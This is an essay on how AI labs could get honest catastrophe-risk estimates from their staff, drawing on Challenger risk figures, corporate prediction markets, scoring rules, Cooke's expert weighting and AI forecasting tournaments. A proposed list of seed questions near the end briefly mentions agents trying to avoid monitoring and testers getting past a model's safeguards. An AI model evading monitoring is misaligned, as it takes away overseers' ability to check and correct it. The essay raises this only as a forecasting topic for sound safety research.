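Respondents predicted that 47% of their colleagues would agree that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in natural language processing (NLP), but 17% did. They predicted that 53% would want more use of ideas from neighbouring sciences, but 82% did, and only 11% of respondents had placed the 82% figure in the right range. They also underestimated how critical their colleagues were of the field. Two-thirds agreed that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than predicted.

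Some of these errors may only reflect uncertainty. Respondents chose from five ranges, such as 40–60%, and people with no idea tend to pick the middle one, which pulls the average prediction towards 50%. But this cannot explain the predictions about linguistic theory. About half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of language structure would be necessary for some important problems, but the average prediction was at least 12 points lower. Respondents apparently overestimated how common the opposing view was because its supporters were vocal.

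More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. Those who called themselves completely confident missed by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group, though the differences between groups were small. Respondents were much more accurate on well-known disputes. For example, they predicted that 49% would say language models could understand language, and 51% said so.

The sample was mostly academic and more American than the field, so some of the mismatch may come from who replied. But even among respondents from industry, 68% agreed on the use of neighbouring sciences, which was more than people had predicted.

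In the same survey, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder. A worried researcher who wrongly assumed that almost nobody shared her view might have kept quiet about it at work. A company's staff could likewise all adjust their answers towards an opinion that few of them hold.

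### Staff surveys in AI labs

Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias arises only when four things are true. The respondent has some audience in mind, thinks it can work out her answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects to pay a price for giving a different one. They list employers among the audiences that people may fear. When an AI company surveys its own staff, the audience is obvious and a price is easy to imagine. (What lab employees in particular stand to gain or lose is a subject of its own.)

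Whether an employer can work out who gave which answer depends mostly on the size of the group. The 2,155 psychologists came from many universities, so individuals were hard to identify. In a survey of 16 colleagues, a manager who sees one estimate of 60% will probably know whose it is from past conversations. If all 16 give the same answer, the manager knows what each of them said. Written reasons are very useful for finding out what a respondent meant, but they make respondents even easier to identify.

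Randomised response and list experiments don't work for such a small group because the added noise would obscure any result. A company surveying 1,000 employees could use Warner's method to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the risk is above 10%, with a standard error of about 4 points. For smaller groups, Blair and colleagues point to methods that separate the person from the answer without adding noise, such as a secret ballot. An outside organisation could collect the forms, paraphrase the reasons and give the company only the overall distribution. Employees would have to trust that organisation but wouldn't need to understand a formula.

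Answers about risk are also harder to protect from bias than answers about past conduct. A psychologist who has falsified data and denies it knows that she is lying. But an engineer who could defend any risk estimate between 10% and 30% can choose 10% because it will cause less trouble, without feeling dishonest. She may not even notice that she has done this, in which case an anonymous survey may not change her answer.

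Few people confess to misconduct they did not commit, so John and her colleagues could treat a higher admission rate as closer to the truth. A lab that asks its staff about risk can't assume that more honest answers will be higher, or that they will be lower, because the approved estimate may be high in one company and low in another. If anonymity lowers the average in the first company and raises it in the second, both changes could be signs of greater honesty.

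Both pressures can exist in the same company. Suppose half of the staff believe the risk is 40% but write 20% because their manager has a launch date, and the other half believe it is 10% but write 30% because their teammates are worried. The average is 25% whether they are honest or not, so a company that compared only the averages of named and anonymous forms would conclude that nobody was shading their answers. It should compare the full distributions, because the honest answers here are 30 points apart and the shaded ones only 10.

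The psychologists' survey applies most directly when a lab asks its staff what they have done, such as whether they have ever left an awkward test result out of a safety report. A yes-or-no question would not distinguish someone who once omitted a duplicate test from someone who does it every month, and it would probably miss some people who did it once. The lab would learn more by asking how many of the last ten reports left something out, and what it was.

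## Risk estimates at NASA and forecasts inside Google

The psychologists answered questions about their own conduct. An employee who estimates the risk of her organisation's product is judging her employer, and she may suffer for an honest answer even if she has done nothing wrong. NASA and Google both left records of such judgements, which researchers can compare with what happened.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

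In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

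Past flights gave some support to a figure near 1 in 100. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were excluded. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk of a solid-fuel rocket failure.

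NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. NASA argued in a February 1985 document that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. If the officials were stating a target, they and the engineers were answering different questions. Feynman reports no calculation behind the figure of 1 in 100,000.

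He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Having three engines would triple the risk, but the shuttle could survive some failures, so he took 1 in 500 as a minimum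 for the whole flight, before adding the risk from known but unsolved problems.

The engineers also disagreed with each other. Rocketdyne's estimate was about 33 times lower than Marshall's. Rocketdyne's engineers had built the engines, so they knew them in detail and also had a reason to defend them.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people counted as a failure. Inspectors often found cracked blades in one of the engine's pumps. American aviation rules treated a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that broke completely. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and an official could sincerely say so. Officials reasoned similarly about the rubber seals in the solid-fuel rockets. On one flight hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three, although the designers had not meant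 the seals to erode at all.

### What the later flights showed

According to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*, the shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and had two fatal accidents that killed 14 people. That is one loss in about 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as management estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. The record therefore discredits management's figure, but two accidents are too few to confirm the engineers', because they are compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 0.2% to 5% per flight.

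NASA later re-estimated the risk of the early shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how analysts combined the lessons of 30 years of flights with NASA's current risk model to calculate the danger at various points in the programme, starting with the first launch. According to the space news site collectSPACE, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. Those odds imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but only one shuttle was lost. Under the same odds, the chance of losing no more than one was about 25%, so the record doesn't refute the model.

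If the model is roughly right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low. Their figure was a thousand times higher than management's, so a wish to reassure people probably doesn't explain most of their error. They probably did not know about some of the dangers. An organisation that relied on its most worried staff for the true figure would still have badly underestimated the risk.

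Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success to keep its funding, which would be shading. Or the managers may have believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers, which would be honest error. The case can't show which is right. Managers had a different job from engineers, probably knew less about the hardware, and had more reason to worry about the budget, and any of these differences could account for the gap. Feynman also spoke to engineers informally after the accident, when hindsight may have raised their estimates. Separating the causes would have required showing the managers the engineers' evidence before the launch, then asking them for a figure both publicly and privately.

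### Betting on the employer

Google provides a better test because its employees forecast the answers to hundreds of questions, and the answers usually became known within a few months. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries (called "Firm X" in the published version). Cowgill had worked at Google and helped create its markets.

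In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on the outcome of an event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a project finishes on time, and it trades at 70 cents. The price implies a probability of about 70%. An employee who thinks the probability is 50% can expect to profit by selling, and her sale pushes the price down.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
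| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 selected employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

The stakes were small even at Google, where prizes came to about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Many of Google's questions were about its official quarterly goals, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a product would launch on time.

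Ford's markets offer the clearest comparison with official forecasts, because the company already employed experts to predict weekly car sales. Over 78 forecasts, the market's average squared error was about 26% lower than the experts', so its typical error was about 14% smaller. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The best combination of the two forecasts still gave some weight to the experts, so their forecasts contained information that the market's lacked. The markets also did better than experts at Google, by about 27%, and at Koch, by 8 to 9%. But those companies had no formal forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred forecasts from the answer ranges that experts chose when setting up the questions. The experts may have put less effort into these than Ford's experts put into forecasting sales.

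### Who was too optimistic

Google's markets overpriced outcomes that were good for the company. The error was largest for projects finishing on schedule, where the price was about 24 percentage points too high after allowing for other pricing errors. The optimism about product quality and demand was small enough to be due to chance, and traders were too pessimistic about outside news. Koch's markets showed no general optimism, but nearly all their questions were about outside events such as commodity prices and elections.

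In their 2013 draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz also reported optimism in Ford's markets on whether focus groups would like new car features, but in the published abstract (2015) they name only Google. Ford traders who expected a feature to do well always had to buy, so the data are consistent with either optimism or a general preference for buying over selling.

At first, Google employees seem to have shaded their forecasts. They were most optimistic about deadlines, which they could influence most and which reflected on their own work. Friends of people on a project were more likely than others to bet on its success. Project members seemed to be too, though the evidence for them alone is weaker. Together, the two groups made about 10% of the trades.

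Other results fit honest error better. Newer employees were more optimistic, perhaps because most came straight from university and mistook deadlines for forecasts. Optimism also rose with the company's share price. The day after a 2% rise, prices of contracts on good outcomes were 3 or 4 percentage points higher, though the effect soon disappeared. A rise in the share price can improve employees' mood, but it gives them little new reason to impress a manager. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that strategy, overconfidence, mood and inexperience all played a part.

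The optimism shrank from about 21 points at the start to nothing by the end. Successful traders bet against it and continued to profit, while people with poor results were more likely to stop trading. Only 36% of those who traded in one quarter traded again in the next. The market may have improved partly because inaccurate traders left and partly because others learned. An ordinary staff survey doesn't have this advantage, since an optimistic new employee's answer counts as much as that of a colleague who has seen several deadlines missed.

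Having many traders also doesn't guarantee many independent opinions. In an earlier paper on Google's markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that the trades of people who sat within a few feet of one another were strongly correlated.

Managers' reactions can matter as much as employees' honesty. Google missed its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project six quarters in a row. Prices in the prediction market had implied a very low chance of success. At a company meeting, a senior executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then described changes to the plan. Google filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four cases at various companies in which senior managers had markets closed or restricted after the markets forecast trouble with a project,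 including one project that became a well-known disaster.

### The best report when alarm has a cost

Google's traders had a small reward for accuracy and possibly a small reason to flatter the company. A scoring rule makes it possible to work out how far the second can outweigh the first. The squared-distance penalty, known as the quadratic scoring rule, rewards honesty only as long as reporting a risk costs the respondent nothing outside the scheme, such as an irritated manager or a smaller bonus. Suppose she believes the probability of an accident is q and reports p. She loses a(1 − p)² dollars if the accident happens and ap² if it doesn't, and her report costs her another b times p elsewhere. Her total expected cost is lowest where its slope, 2a(p − q) + b, is zero, so her best report is

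p = q − b/(2a),

or zero if that would be negative.

If a is $1,000 and b is $40, each percentage point of risk she reports costs her only 40 cents, and her best report is two percentage points below her belief.

| What she believes | What she reports | Part of the risk that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 4% |
| 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 5% | 3% | 40% |
| 2% | 0% | all of it |
| 0.1% | 0% | all of it |

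A very small incentive is enough to produce this, because the scoring rule penalizes small departures from the truth so lightly. Someone who believes 5% and reports 3% adds 40 cents to her expected loss under the rule and saves 80 cents in outside costs. If the outside cost were $20 per percentage point reported, even someone certain of disaster would do best to report zero.

Small probabilities are therefore the easiest to erase. A company that knew a and b could add two points back to a report of 3%, but it couldn't recover the belief behind a report of zero, which might be anything from 0% to 2%. If every member of a team believed the risk was 2%, they would all report no risk. Where colleagues reward alarm, the shift would go the other way, and someone who believed the risk was 0.1% would report 2.1%, or 21 times her actual estimate.

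Larger payments reduce the shading, but the sums become impractical for rare events. If a forecaster believes the probability is 1% and b is still $40, the company would have to set a at $20,000 to keep the shading to a tenth of that probability. For a belief of 1 in 10,000, it would have to set a at $2 million.

A logarithmic rule distorts reports of small probabilities less. It charges a × ln(1/p) if the event happens and a × ln(1/(1 − p)) if it does not. The software behind the Ford and Koch markets used a version of this rule to set prices. With the same a and b, someone who believed the risk was 2% would report about 1.9% instead of zero. But if the accident happened, she would owe nearly $4,000, and someone who had reported one in a million would owe about $13,800. Few employers could collect such sums from their staff, and capping the loss would remove the rule's advantage for the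 smallest probabilities.

### An event that ends the payments

Both rules assume that the company will settle accounts whatever happens. If the event is a catastrophe that kills the respondent or destroys the payment system, she will never pay for having missed it. Only the loss from a false alarm remains, and under the quadratic rule it has an expected value of

(1 − q)ap².

This is smallest when p is zero, unless she is certain the catastrophe will happen. A person who thinks extinction is 90% likely and cares only about the money should therefore report 0%. This is true even without an outside penalty, and raising a doesn't change her best answer.

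Less extreme disasters cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose an accident would have a 50% chance of bankrupting the company, in which case she would escape her loss. If she believed the chance of an accident was 5%, her best report would be about 2.6%.

The company could instead pay her more now for a higher estimate, and make her repay the money with a premium if the catastrophe hasn't happened by some date. This would be a loan, so her answer would depend on how much she wants cash now as well as on what she believes, and the company would have to wait years to be repaid. It could avoid the wait by using rewards that don't need a known outcome, such as the Bayesian truth serum, or by scoring people against other forecasters, but neither method would show whether the estimate was right.

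### When people see the payoffs

Even when the outcome is known and nobody has a reason to misstate their beliefs, a scoring rule may fail because people respond to it in ways the theory doesn't predict. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a popular version of the quadratic rule that pays in chances of winning a prize rather than in money. Paying this way should keep people honest even if they dislike financial risk.

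Students saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability that the computer would select the red one, for example 8 in 10. They then had to state how likely red was, so a correct answer only required repeating the number. The instructions told everyone that honesty gave the best chance of winning $8. For a true probability of 80%, the payment rule gave these chances of winning.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
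|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When students could see such figures, 41.5% of their answers were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that knew about the prize but not the figures. Another group started without the figures but learned its chances of winning after each round, and its rate of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues found the same problem with the ordinary quadratic rule, where showing people the payoffs raised the share of false answers from 25.6% to 39.2%.

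Students who saw the figures tended to move their answers towards 50%. This is tempting because, as the table shows, a student who reports 70% instead of 80% gives up only one percentage point of her overall chance, worth 8 cents, and does much better if the computer selects blue. A calculator that worked out the overall chances reduced the false answers to 32.5%, so confusion about the arithmetic explains only part of the problem.

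These errors can change a study's conclusions. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people how likely they were to have come first in an arithmetic contest. When the payoffs were hidden, men rated their chances about 15 percentage points higher than did women who had performed equally well. When the payoffs were visible, the gap was 4 points, which could be due to chance.

In a staff survey about rare accidents, a pull towards 50% would raise the estimates, while an outside penalty for alarm would lower them. A company that saw an average of 3% couldn't tell which effect had been stronger. The urn experiment doesn't show how far people would move from 1%, because the lowest probability it used was 20%.

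Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful answers in practice. In their 2022 paper, they suggest asking simpler questions with starker rewards, such as whether a probability is above the level at which a decision would change. That would suit a company whose policy requires action above a certain risk, though someone whose estimate is just over that level could still avoid trouble by saying no. Hiding the payoffs gave the most accurate answers in the urn experiment, but those students had nothing to gain by lying, whereas an employee who expects to be punished for an alarming answer has good reason to ask what the reward is for an honest one.

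## Weighting experts by their record

An ordinary staff survey gives everyone's answer the same weight. Analysts who assess the risks of reactors and volcanoes often test their experts on questions with known answers, then rely mostly on those who did well. Forecasting researchers have tried related methods on AI. Test questions about AI are easy to find, but they may have little to do with a catastrophe.

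### Cooke's classical model

Colson and Cooke (2018) note in *Expert Elicitation* that expert judgement is hard to validate because people turn to it when they have no other data. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, addressed this with seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For example, if the real question is how poisonous a gas is to people, the seed questions might be about measurements in animals.

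*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels that used this method, which Cooke called the classical model. Of the 521 experts, 231 assessed volcanoes or dams and 98 assessed nuclear risks.

For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. Her numbers divide the possible values into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is calibrated, about one true value in ten should fall below her first number or above her third.

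The calibration score measures how well the results fit. If N is the number of seeds, pᵢ the probability of bin i and sᵢ the share of true values that landed in it, the analyst calculates

T = 2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

T is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck, so a score near zero means the scored expert's probabilities are probably wrong.

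An expert could be calibrated but useless if her ranges were enormous. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is

Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of the whole range of plausible values that bin i covers. The analyst averages this over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off at which the combined forecast itself scores best on the seeds.

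Suppose Maria and Tom answer ten seed questions, each with plausible values from 0 to 100, and each person gives the same three numbers for every question.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers given | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

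On the question that matters, Maria answers 10, 30 and 50, and Tom answers 50, 60 and 70. The median of the combined forecast is 50 if they count equally and about 35 with the weights above.

Calibration matters far more than information in this formula. If six of Tom's ten ranges had missed instead of four, with three misses on each side, his calibration score would have been 0.0018 and his weight less than half a percent. Narrowing his ranges to look well informed is therefore risky. With enough seeds, an expert who wants as much weight as possible does best by stating what she believes, so the weights work like a proper scoring rule.

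### Tests against a plain average

Cooke and Goossens compared the weighted forecast with a plain average of the experts' forecasts and with the best single expert's forecast. The weighted forecast beat both in 27 of the 45 panels. In another 15, it was identical to the best expert's forecast because that expert had received all the weight. The plain average did best in one panel.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison favoured Cooke's method because it scored the forecasts with the method's own formula and on the same seed questions that had set the weights.

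Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, addressed the second problem. For 49 later studies, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, repeating this for each possible split. The weighted forecast did better in 42 of the 49. But they still scored the forecasts with the method's own formula, and on calibration alone the plain average did better, with a mean score of 0.54 against 0.43. The weighted forecast scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release may care more about avoiding surprises than about narrow ranges, in which case the plain average looks better.

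Only 133 of the 516 experts would individually pass a standard test of calibration at the 5% level. To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas we would expect two or three if the differences were only luck.

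Some experts are better than others, but ten questions may not be enough to identify them. The critics Bolger and Rowe calculated in 2015 that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). The weights can also be unstable, as in Cooke's own data from a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none to all of the total, depending on which three seed questions the analysts had left out.

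Seed questions can also be too similar. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the calibration score treats each seed as a separate test. If one unexpected event moves many of the answers in the same direction, a calibrated expert who missed only that event will seem to have failed many times. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seeds held about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, they can never hold more information than about 15 independent seeds, however many are added.

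Seed questions also have to test the right knowledge. Cooke and Goossens report that experts' scores on general knowledge questions don't predict how well they do in their own field. A study of space debris used seeds about how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers had varied randomly. A Dutch study of dike failures used more relevant seeds. They were about how predicted water levels compared with measured ones at about 2 metres above the baseline, and the real questions were about the same comparison above 3.5 metres. When an analyst can't find relevant seeds, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on a performance-weighted answer and pursuing another aim, such as describing the range of opinion.

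### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on various dangers. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

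Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove a forecast for 2100 wrong. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed a workload that wore them down and slow written exchanges between mostly anonymous usernames.

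One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the tournament's report, according to which about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction, so the experts who stayed to the end may have been unusually worried to begin with.

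By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

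Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Someone who expects all technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on the climate ones, so the ranking depends partly on which questions were asked. Typical individuals in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

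### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest a form of peer prediction for questions whose answers come too late to be used for rewarding forecasters. The organiser divides good forecasters into two separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth can best match its median by looking for the truth herself.

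They tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who each made ten forecasts on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases. A third of them could win $100 for being closest to the actual outcomes. Another third could win it for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest entered a lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the outcomes.

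The test was easier than the intended use in one respect. The superforecasters on the panel could win money for accuracy once the outcomes were known, so they had a reason to base their forecasts on what would actually happen. Those who tried to match them were therefore indirectly predicting the outcomes too, whereas on a question about extinction both groups would only be predicting each other's answers.

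The method can then reward people for agreeing on a wrong answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They might all answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one of them will always do the work and that careful work leads everyone to the same figure.

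Their model also shows what happens to someone who disagrees with the group. Suppose she cares about the truth with strength α and about the prize with strength π, and that both losses grow with the square of her distance from the target. If she believes q and expects the others to say m, her best report is

(αq + πm) / (α + π).

If an expert believes the probability is 20%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should report 6.5%.

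The same thing happens when she knows something the others don't. Karger, Monrad and colleagues would use large teams, so that someone on the other side probably knows it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This works for an obscure newspaper article but not for a test result that only a lab's own staff have seen. An employee paid to match outsiders' answers would do best to ignore her inside information, which is the reason to ask her.

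In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk, while those most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts. This is weak evidence against high estimates, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone whose forecast is far from the median will usually predict the median badly, even if her own forecast is right.

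### Newer panels

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. They include industry leaders, but the main results of the ninth survey, from May and June 2026, don't show how AI company staff answered.

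That survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts.

| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At most one of these rows can be scored, because progress can't be both slow and rapid. The experts and superforecasters were much closer on a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. The two groups seem to agree that AI will do serious harm, and their large disagreement in 2022 was over whether it could kill nearly everyone.

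A small pilot found a similar pattern. METR (2025), in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18% when they imagined that AI systems had outdone human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. But on extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, the experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, and the gap remained when both groups imagined that the acceleration had happened. The exact numbers mean little with so few people, and METR notes that its experts don't represent AI experts generally. But the answers suggest that test results could settle disputes about AI's future capabilities sooner than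 disputes about the effects of those capabilities.

The research group Epoch AI has reviewed 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Most of those with professional or academic experience of AI had five years of it or less, and three-quarters of the whole group gave more than a 10% chance that very capable AI would turn out extremely badly. Their median forecasts were good on most benchmarks. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it was 40.7%. They were much less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

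### From six months to catastrophe

No study has shown that people who are accurate about the next six months are also accurate about catastrophe. Researchers can't score forecasts of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they can only check whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different long-term views from less accurate ones. So far, they mostly don't. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

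Short-term skill could still matter despite these results, because scores based on 38 questions are noisy enough to hide a weak correlation. But a lab can't currently use those scores to decide whether to believe the employee who says 20% or the one who says 0.1%.

Waiting for more answers may not help much either. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked together for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. They expected the best one to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The two sides expected to see much the same things over the next few years and to draw different conclusions from them.

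Cooke's model has better evidence behind it because its seed questions are usually much closer to its real questions, as with the Dutch water levels. No seed question is that close to extinction, so his fallback seems right, and a lab should publish the spread of its staff's answers without weighting them.

### Seed questions for lab staff

A lab could still use seeds for nearer questions, such as whether a model can replace a junior researcher within three months. LEAP has asked about some suitable subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its eighth survey covered near-term progress in the length of task that AI models can complete. An earlier one covered hiring at technology companies, among other subjects, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*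 describes. Lab staff could answer more specific questions about their own models, giving 5%, 50% and 95% values for each:

- What share of last quarter's junior research tasks will the new model finish without help?
- How many hours will an outside tester need to get past its safeguards?
- In how many of the next 10,000 internal runs will an agent try to avoid monitoring?
- How much better will beginners do on a laboratory exercise with the model's help than without it?
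- How many serious faults will a second reviewer find in code that the model wrote and one reviewer approved?
- What did an earlier model score on a test whose results the respondent never saw?

The questions about past models and human reviewers are there so that the answers don't all depend on how strong the next model is. The lab shouldn't ask the team that builds the safeguards how long the safeguards will last, since that team can influence the result.

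The wording of the questions also has to be exact. LEAP asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

Good seed questions would expose overconfidence, but they would not stop experts from shading their answers. Someone who wants a release to go ahead has every reason to answer the seed questions honestly, because that earns her weight. She can then understate the risk on the question that counts, which she can easily identify. If she has earned 80% of the weight, as Maria did, her shading will also distort the combined estimate the most.

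Lab staff would need stronger anonymity than Cooke's panels usually provide. Cooke and Goossens advise discouraging a client who asks which expert gave "crazy" answers, but they would name the expert if the client insisted. That may be acceptable for independent volcanologists, but in a lab the client is the respondent's employer, so an outside organisation should hold the names.

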